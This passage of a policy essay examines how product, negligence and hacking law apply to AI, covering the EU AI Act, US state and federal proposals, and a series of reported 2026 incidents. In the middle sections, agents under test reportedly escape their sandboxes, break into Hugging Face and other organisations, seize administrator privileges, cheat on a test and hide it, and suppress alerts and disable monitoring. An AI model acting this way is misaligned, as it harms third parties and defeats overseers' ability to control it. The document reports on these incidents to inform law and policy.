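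Technical rules are also easy to sidestep. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on crops altered with recombinant DNA, which seed producers avoided by using chemicals and radiation. These cause random mutations and may be just as risky. The paper recommends rules based on what people use AI for and what effects it has. It would allow technical rules only where other rules are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the costs. One such rule might require image generators to include filters against fake intimate pictures of real people.

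Relins and Birks draw a different lesson, because they doubt that the organisations using AI can judge whether it is safe. Under official guidance, police forces should have experts evaluate a tool and have a person check its output. But Relins and Birks argue that experts have no agreed criteria for judging a general model, and that checking its output defeats the point of using it. An officer who reads an AI summary of a witness statement can only notice an omission by reading the statement, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Restricting these checks to high-stakes uses doesn't help much, because a routine summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

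They therefore want safety rules to follow "the model, not the wrapper", so that a tool built on a general model counts as general-purpose AI even if its task looks narrow. Under their proposal, police forces would favour purpose-built tools where practical, and would pause operational use of general models until researchers had enough evidence about particular policing tasks. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could order a new evaluation when a model changed.

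This preprint argues from existing research and does not measure how often police tools fail. Its argument is convincing for summaries and judgments, but too strong for tasks whose answers people can check. A force could check the number plates that a tool extracts from 1,000 reports against the reports themselves, just as the employer could count shortlisted men and women. Human checking is also more useful than the preprint suggests. A force that fully rechecked one summary in 20 could estimate the tool's error rate and still save most of the work. But it would not know which of the unchecked summaries were wrong, and that could be unacceptable in child protection.

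The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The police regulator that Relins and Birks propose would approve particular uses in one sector, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues do not think model developers should escape responsibility for later harm. The remaining disagreement is about who must produce the evidence. A rule about police use won't achieve much if it requires each force to assess something that only the developer can examine.

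Rules about how AI systems are used also need someone who can comply with them. An employer or a police force can keep records and pay for tests, but a mother asking a chatbot about her son's medicine can't, and it would be unreasonable to require her to. For consumer chatbots, the developer is often the only organisation that could carry out such duties.

### Electricity and computers are general too

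Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that earlier technologies were also general-purpose. Governments wrote rules for appliances, wiring and workplaces as people found uses for electricity, without listing every use before power stations opened. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they support a similar approach to AI, saying regulators are right to focus more on its use than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

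They also compare a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that cannot be used for bad things". Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is a criminal or works in marketing. Email filters and browser warnings catch more fraud than restricting the model would, and they do not stop honest people from writing emails.

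This reply works well when harm depends on context, as with phishing, and in hiring, where the employer knows the job and already has legal duties. It works less well when the fault lies in the model. A model that recommends an adult dose for a small child is wrong in every application, and it is faulty in a way that a computer used for fraud is not.

Electricity law also covers faults in the supply itself. Grid operators have to keep the voltage within set limits. In *Cafpi v Enedis* (2022), a case about damage from a power surge, the EU's Court of Justice held that a grid operator counts as a producer under product liability law if it changes the voltage before delivery. So the comparison with electricity supports rules for general models as well as rules for their uses. But voltage is a single number that anyone can measure at a socket, and appliance makers know what range to design for.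 A company can't establish that a model is safe to build on from a similarly short list of measurements.

Product law has also dealt with faulty parts that many manufacturers shared. Some of Takata's airbag inflators exploded and killed people, and the American recall covered about 67 million inflators across many makes of car. Garages could fix the cars because an inflator is a separate, replaceable part.

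Wang and colleagues argue that AI models often do not stay separate from the products they are built into. American law holds a component's supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or in some cases because of how it became part of the larger product, so courts have to distinguish the component from the rest. If another company retrains a model, the court has to work out what that company changed and whether the change caused the harm, which makes the case longer and more expensive.

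This objection is strongest when a company has altered the model itself. But many applications only send instructions to an unaltered model on the developer's computers. In those cases, investigators could send the model the same question with and without the application's instructions and see whether the dangerous answer appears both times. They would need to repeat the test many times, since answers vary, and they would need access to the version in use at the time. A rule on keeping records and old versions could ease these practical problems.

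### Products with no older equivalent

Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* raises a different objection, that product regulation depends on comparing a new product with a similar older one. Regulators can ask whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver, or whether e-cigarettes are healthier than ordinary cigarettes. He expects AI to do things that have no close equivalent, so regulators would have nothing suitable to compare it with.

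Leicht also thinks that regulators will struggle to weigh benefits in one field against harms in another. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children can also help a criminal learn, but crime agencies and education departments each see only the effect in their own field. He thinks this would lead to restrictions that are each reasonable on their own but together block useful products. He adds that a company cannot defend itself against an injury claim by showing how many other people its system has helped.

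The risk-utility test for design defects is more flexible than this suggests, but courts usually apply it by comparing a product with a safer version of itself. A chatbot company could therefore argue that a safeguard would make its product much less useful, but it could not defend dangerous dosing advice that it could easily have prevented by pointing out that the chatbot also gives good recipes.

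The missing baseline is also a smaller problem for single uses than for AI as a whole, because people got recipes, medical advice and shortlists of job applicants from other sources before chatbots existed. It can still be hard to choose which source to compare a chatbot with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gets 2% of dose questions seriously wrong, while pharmacists get 0.5% wrong and people searching the web get 5% wrong. The chatbot is then less reliable than a pharmacist but more reliable than a web search. The fairer comparison depends on which of the two a user would otherwise have relied on, so a regulator would need to know how many users belong to each group.

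Leicht would move regulation from products to inputs, meaning the companies that build AI and the control of data, models and computing power. He accepts that this would allow some preventable harms, including scams, in the near future. That is a serious drawback for uses where product rules can work. Wang and colleagues would also object to using computing power as a measure of danger, but their criticism applies less clearly to Leicht's suggestion of transparency rules for whole companies.

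### How the EU AI Act handles purpose

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a test of these arguments because it adapts the EU's product rules to AI. Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider (the EU's term for the developer) must manage the system's risks, document its design, show that it meets the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark also used on toys and appliances. After release, the provider must monitor the system, and national authorities can order its withdrawal. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider assesses compliance itself.

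Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent check before sale. The second covers listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only within the existing areas.

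The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. This definition is hard to apply to general chatbots. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT determines its purpose. An employer that uses such a tool to rank applicants may therefore take on the duties of a provider.

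The draft guidelines put more responsibility on the developer. If a developer presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this if the developer's advertisements promote that use. For example, a developer that advertises its chatbot to recruiters could not shift responsibility to a recruiter who uses it.

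Even if a developer excludes hiring everywhere, an employer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must document a model it did not build. The Act normally requires the original provider to hand over information to help, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This may be fair to the developer, and it should discourage employers from ignoring the exclusion. But if they ignore it anyway, the duties fall on the organisation least able to meet them, as Relins and Birks warn.

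The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### The changes of July 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and that national authorities had not set up their assessment systems in time. The main dates are now as follows:

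| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
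| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay affects the part of the EU's AI Act that most resembles product law. National Law Review cautions that it is not a general pause in EU regulation. The duties on general-purpose models, which have less precedent, took effect first.

The amendments also make intended purpose more important in deciding what counts as a safety component, though less important in another place. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An assistant designed purely for convenience does not qualify merely because it is inside a regulated machine.

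The new ban on intimate images covers systems intended to make them, as well as any system on the market that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The maker of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by stating a different purpose for the product. The maker has to use measures such as filters or training the model to refuse, and respond when people get around them.

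This is close to the filter requirement that Wang and colleagues consider a possible exception to their preference for rules about use. It also suggests that a product rule can work for a system with no fixed purpose if regulators can describe the forbidden output. They could perhaps describe a few other serious failures, such as recommending a dose above the official maximum. Even that rule would need exceptions, because specialists sometimes prescribe more. Most bad advice is much harder to define.

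### The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models because lawmakers did not expect rules based on purpose to cover them. Their developers must prepare technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. These duties address part of the deployer's problem, since a company building a medical product on such a model can at least get a description of the model's abilities and limits.

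Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can add models below that threshold, and developers can argue that theirs should not count. The threshold is the kind of technical proxy that Wang and colleagues criticise. Xavier (2026) adds in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that models have recently improved through extra training and longer processing when they answer, so rules tied only to the scale of initial training will miss some of the gains.

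The Commission's powers over models with no single purpose resemble those of an ordinary product-safety authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the office's enforcement role.

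The EU's rules on systemic risk are limited because they concern large-scale harm. The EU offers developers a code of practice as a way to comply, and it requires them to examine four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong dose does not clearly fit any of these categories. If its maker has also excluded medical use, the chatbot may not count as a medical device or a high-risk system. The family of a patient harmed by a wrong dose would then depend mainly on product liability, under which a court can consider foreseeable use as well as intended use.

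Few other governments have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do, so most of these governments follow the approach that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

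EU rules may still affect models outside the EU, though Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. A company can easily give European customers extra documents and sell the same model everywhere else without them. But if it changes the model itself to meet EU rules, maintaining a less safe version for other countries may not be worth the cost.

### American laws on large developers

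Several American states have passed or considered rules for the companies that build AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, describe their assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties on large developers.

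SB 53 borrows from product-safety regulation by requiring developers to publish information about a model, including its intended uses, when they release it. But unlike in product law, the stated uses do not determine which regulator is responsible, which tests apply or how much risk is acceptable. California does not approve models, and SB 53 neither lets an agency recall them nor gives injured people a new right to compensation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company fails to follow its own plan.

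SB 53 also leaves out most of the harms that product law covers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Faulty dosing answers that harmed one child in each of 60 towns would probably not count as a single incident, even if they all came from the same model. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. This gap is serious because a single fault in an AI system can spread to many products.

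These laws depart from product law, but they have precedents elsewhere in ordinary regulation. An American factory that holds more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must file a risk-management plan, whatever it makes with them. SB 53 treats large models similarly. The main difference is that scientists can usually predict what a given quantity of chlorine would do if it escaped, whereas the amount of computing used to train a model is a much rougher guide to the harm it could cause.

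New York came closer to extending product law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition would have been a safety standard for the model itself, though it covered only very large harms. Later amendments removed it and brought the law closer to California's.

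## Systems that act without step-by-step instruction

A chatbot's user decides what to do with its answer, whereas an agent carries out the task and chooses many of the steps itself. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about severe AI risks, describes a case from 2026 in which a man asked an agent called OpenClaw to book him into a class at his gym. The agent broke into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list, which he had not asked it to do.

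### Foresight, fault and control

Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents produce outcomes that developers and deployers "cannot fully anticipate". The argument from autonomy is that this undermines the usual basis for liability, because courts usually look for someone who could have foreseen the harm, failed to take reasonable care and had control over whatever caused it. When a driver runs a red light, that person is the driver. When an agent asked to make a gym booking breaks into the gym's computer, it is harder to find such a person. The user expected only a booking, the developer had never heard of the gym, and neither was watching. Even if the gym identifies the step that harmed it, it can't name a person who chose that step.

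American courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, so harm from an AI system can be foreseeable even if its developer could not predict each step. A developer that trains an agent to find security flaws can foresee that it might break into a computer, even without knowing which one. A person can also be at fault without choosing the harmful step, as when a kennel owner carelessly leaves a gate open and a dog gets out and bites someone.

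Control is a bigger problem. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a US Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that Painter described companies using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If a company took every known precaution and its agent still caused harm, a court might find nobody at fault, so it matters how careful the companies were in the incidents of 2026.

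### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had entered part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose agents they were, and it informed law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

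OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It intended to keep the agents off the internet. But according to a legal complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it had switched off the production classifiers, the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Painter's figures in Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The agents were trying to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

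The damage appears to have been small. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

OpenAI had some warning. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 4 July, the agents' changes to an internal system caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered that they had obtained administrator privileges. It revoked the privileges, patched the system and carried on. Within days, the agents built a new message board.

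Other incidents came to light afterwards:

- In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems had to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later traced the packages to OpenAI.
- In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny reports that Australia found out from an email. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.
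- Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. It disclosed at the end of July that several of its Claude models had left supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, starting in April. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that one of them also made an unauthorised attempt to reach money and planted harmful code in a software repository.
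- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cyber testing.

According to California's attorney general, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public by mid-November. Most of the incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company. Tests with safeguards removed are also a poor guide to how often agents on sale break into computers. The gym case involved an agent in ordinary use, but it is a single report.

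### The Hugging Face attack under product law

Suppose Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to pay for its losses. A product liability claim would run into trouble at almost every step.

1. **A product on the market.** American strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product. The attack was mainly the work of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved, but OpenAI was running those agents itself in a test. The new EU directive exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market, and in any case it came too late for this attack.
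2. **A victim who can claim.** The EU directive compensates people, not companies. American law does let companies sue.
3. **The right kind of loss.** American product claims seldom cover purely financial loss, which lawyers call the economic loss rule. Hugging Face mostly lost staff time and money spent on repairs. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property at all.
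4. **A defect.** OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into computers, and they could. Hugging Face could reply that a safe agent would have respected the limits of the test. But much of the failure was in the test environment and the supervision, which OpenAI was not selling.

The attack looks more like a factory accident than an injury from a defective product. When a chemical leaks from a plant, the neighbours can sue over how the company ran the plant without showing that the chemical was defective or on sale, and inspectors can visit before anything leaks. This law is also old, so the attack does not refute the claim that AI's harms resemble earlier ones. But it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI does harm mainly when people put it to use, and it falls outside rules that apply only once a product goes on the market.

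Product law would apply more easily to the gym's agent, which was already in public use. But OpenClaw is open-source software, which the EU directive exempts if it is supplied outside commercial activity, and a scrambled waiting list is unlikely to count as an injury.

### Negligence

A negligence claim does not depend on whether the model was on sale. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused its loss.

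The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong. OpenAI removed safeguards, found in early July that agents had seized administrator privileges, and resumed the tests within days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also points out that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

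OpenAI answers that the state has singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be true, but it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

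It can be hard to prove that better precautions would have prevented the harm. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), a Lawfare article, suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called loss of chance. Suppose an attack cost its victim $1 million, and better monitoring would have had a 40% chance of stopping it. The victim would get nothing under the ordinary rule, because the attack would probably have happened anyway, but would get $400,000, or 40% of the loss, under loss of chance.

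The economic loss rule is also an obstacle to a negligence claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court held that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses after a huge gas leak drove their customers away. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents entered its own machines, but it would have to persuade a court that the intrusion counts as property damage.

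### Hacking laws

Hacking laws deal with this kind of loss directly. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit these laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

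On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, which also covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. The suit relies on another California law, in force since January, which stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

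The second law rules out the simplest argument from autonomy, that the company is not responsible because the agent acted alone. But defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law does not establish that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. LASST's best evidence may be the decision to resume testing in July, when OpenAI already knew that agents had gained privileges they should not have had. Even then, OpenAI could have known that agents might misbehave again without knowing that they would enter another company's computers.

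LASST, which was not itself hacked, sued OpenAI because Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). By then Nvidia, the chip maker, had agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST's claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing people about the attack. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). LASST is seeking a court order, not damages.

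Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring out information that regulators lack, but this depends on victims wanting to sue, and a company that works closely with AI developers may prefer to stay on good terms with them.

A state can sue without the victim's cooperation. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI on California's behalf, alleging unfair competition, based partly on misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or many people. Governments have long used public nuisance law against polluting factories. California is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more. No court has ruled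 on the claims.

### Is existing law enough?

In his Lawfare article, published before these attacks, Herbosch argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people commonly assume. Like Sharkey, he wants the law to put pressure on whoever can best prevent harm, usually the developer, which chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards.

Herbosch would also hold users liable for risks they understand. His examples include a doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate and someone who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. Users would carry less responsibility for systems too complex for them to judge. Developers would have a duty to warn users, though he accepts that a warning can't convey every risk of a complicated system.

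Herbosch concludes that negligence and product liability can handle agents with "targeted adjustments", though one of these is substantial. Most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts would normally treat them as design defects and weigh the system's risks against its benefits. He would instead treat poor training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. But to find a manufacturing defect, courts need a specification to compare the product with, as in *Ford v. Ledesma*, and training data rarely has one that is exact enough.

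Herbosch writes that current tort law does not give developers enough incentive to make AI safe, so his article supports the claim that existing kinds of law could work if adapted, not that they already do. The Hugging Face attack also exposes a gap in his plan, because his stricter product rules do not apply to a system still under test. Responsibility is easy to divide between developer and user in this case, since OpenAI was both, but the victim can only claim negligence.

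The security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI agents to employees and other human representatives. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability*, he argues that if a company is liable for its human writers' mistakes, it should be liable for an AI system's mistakes too. Otherwise, companies could escape responsibility by replacing people with software.

This comparison answers the argument from autonomy more directly than Herbosch's does, because employees also take steps that nobody else chose. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

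But employers usually aren't liable when an employee acts for purposes of their own. According to LASST's complaint, some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their recorded reasoning. OpenAI could use this to argue that the agents had left their assigned work. Hugging Face could reply that they were still trying to do well on OpenAI's test and had no private life outside it. A court would also have to decide whether software can commit a wrong. It could ask whether a person who did the same thing would be liable, but it would still have to decide how to treat wrongs that require intent.

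Schneier's rule makes the deployer responsible, which is reasonable for OpenAI but less so for a small shop using an agent it can't inspect. British law on automated vehicles shifts responsibility from the person in the car towards the manufacturer or software developer. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, proposes grading agents by autonomy so that courts and insurers can make similar judgments.

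Some developers are trying to shift responsibility to their business customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make these customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can settle which of the two companies ultimately pays, but it can't take away the rights of anyone who didn't sign it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Nobody can sue over or investigate a break-in they don't know about. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI doubts this shows that the EU AI Act's reporting rules work, because it was far from clear that OpenAI had a legal duty to report.

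The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, but property here appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the Act did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

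The Commission's guidelines are broader and include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Their examples include the theft of a model and a model copying itself out of a secure environment. LawAI takes the second example to suggest that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice that OpenAI signed has a similar rule. Neither document binds courts.

The internal model raised another difficulty because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol probably brought the incident within the rules. If so, a useful report would have to cover the internal model too. If the attack had involved only the internal model, a developer could more easily have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

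OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI wants the Commission to state that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and possibly near misses too. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do.

Under California's SB 53, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have already happened, even when a model escapes its developer's control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI recommends requiring reports of observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also recommends giving the state new powers to investigate.

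Those powers could matter because Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that the company answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, and has published technical and independent reports.

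### Proposals in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley focused the hearing of 30 September 2026 largely on liability. He called agents a product and summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law might already apply to agents, though he expected years of confusing case law. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, a rule that would probably not cover the Hugging Face attack.

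The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main rules, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act:

| Who | When they would be liable |
|---|---|
| Operator | Knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss |
| Developer | Knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |

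Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them. In a case like Hugging Face, this would remove much of the dispute over intent, because OpenAI was testing its models for the ability to hack and so knew they might have it. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The Senate bill is milder than Hawley's slogan. The Economist has raised the possibility of treating AI developers like the owners of dangerous animals, who generally have to pay for injuries the animals cause, however well they were caged. Under the bill, a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable. The bill therefore does little for a victim when an agent defeats those precautions, which is the situation in which the argument from autonomy is strongest.

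Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She and Representative Jay Obernolte have also introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power comes closer to a recall power over systems that nobody has bought yet, but its threshold is so high that it would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

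Many Republicans are reluctant to regulate AI. At the hearing, Senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules. On 29 September, he announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, and the Hawley-Murphy bill was still a proposal in November.

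### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. In 2025 they had warned against making model developers responsible for risks in settings that other people control. The two positions are consistent when a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did, but less obviously so when it sells agents to others.

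The essay distinguishes alignment from control. Alignment means changing a model to make it less likely to do harm, for example through further training. Control means measures outside the model, such as restricting what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that OpenAI neglected known control methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They consider control an unsolved problem and want more research, better tools, and standards for how companies organise their safety work.

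They also admit that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, including cybersecurity. These admissions weaken two premises of their argument about accidents: that harm comes mainly from use, and that companies have enough reason of their own to prevent it. The argument therefore depends more on regulation to fill the gaps.

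Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim about continuity has held up: dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless, so society has time to react. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. The essay leaves open whether companies will change their behaviour as a result.

The record only partly supports this claim. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for several days before the company noticed, and outsiders traced the RubyGems packages. People can count only the incidents someone has detected, so the known cases will tend to make agents look worse at hiding than they are. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

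In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety had already drawn a different lesson from the attacks, which it regards as evidence of misalignment. The center expects AI to improve much faster than computer security, which could take years to become strong enough to contain AI. It therefore expects more escapes unless companies deliberately slow development. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing group Apollo Research, told senators that some models already reason in ways people can't fully read, and that researchers have no reliable solution.

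This disagreement affects how much liability law can do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, courts can require companies to use precautions that already exist, and ordinary negligence law gives courts much of what they need to do so. But a negligence claim would fail if, as the Center for AI Safety argues, a company might take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of its system. The law would then need strict liability, or a regulator with power over testing.

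An incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, offers some evidence for both views. California's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas detection in July had taken days. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. An automatic stop is one of the ordinary engineering measures that Narayanan and Kapoor had expected companies to use.

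## Fast adoption, monitoring and recall

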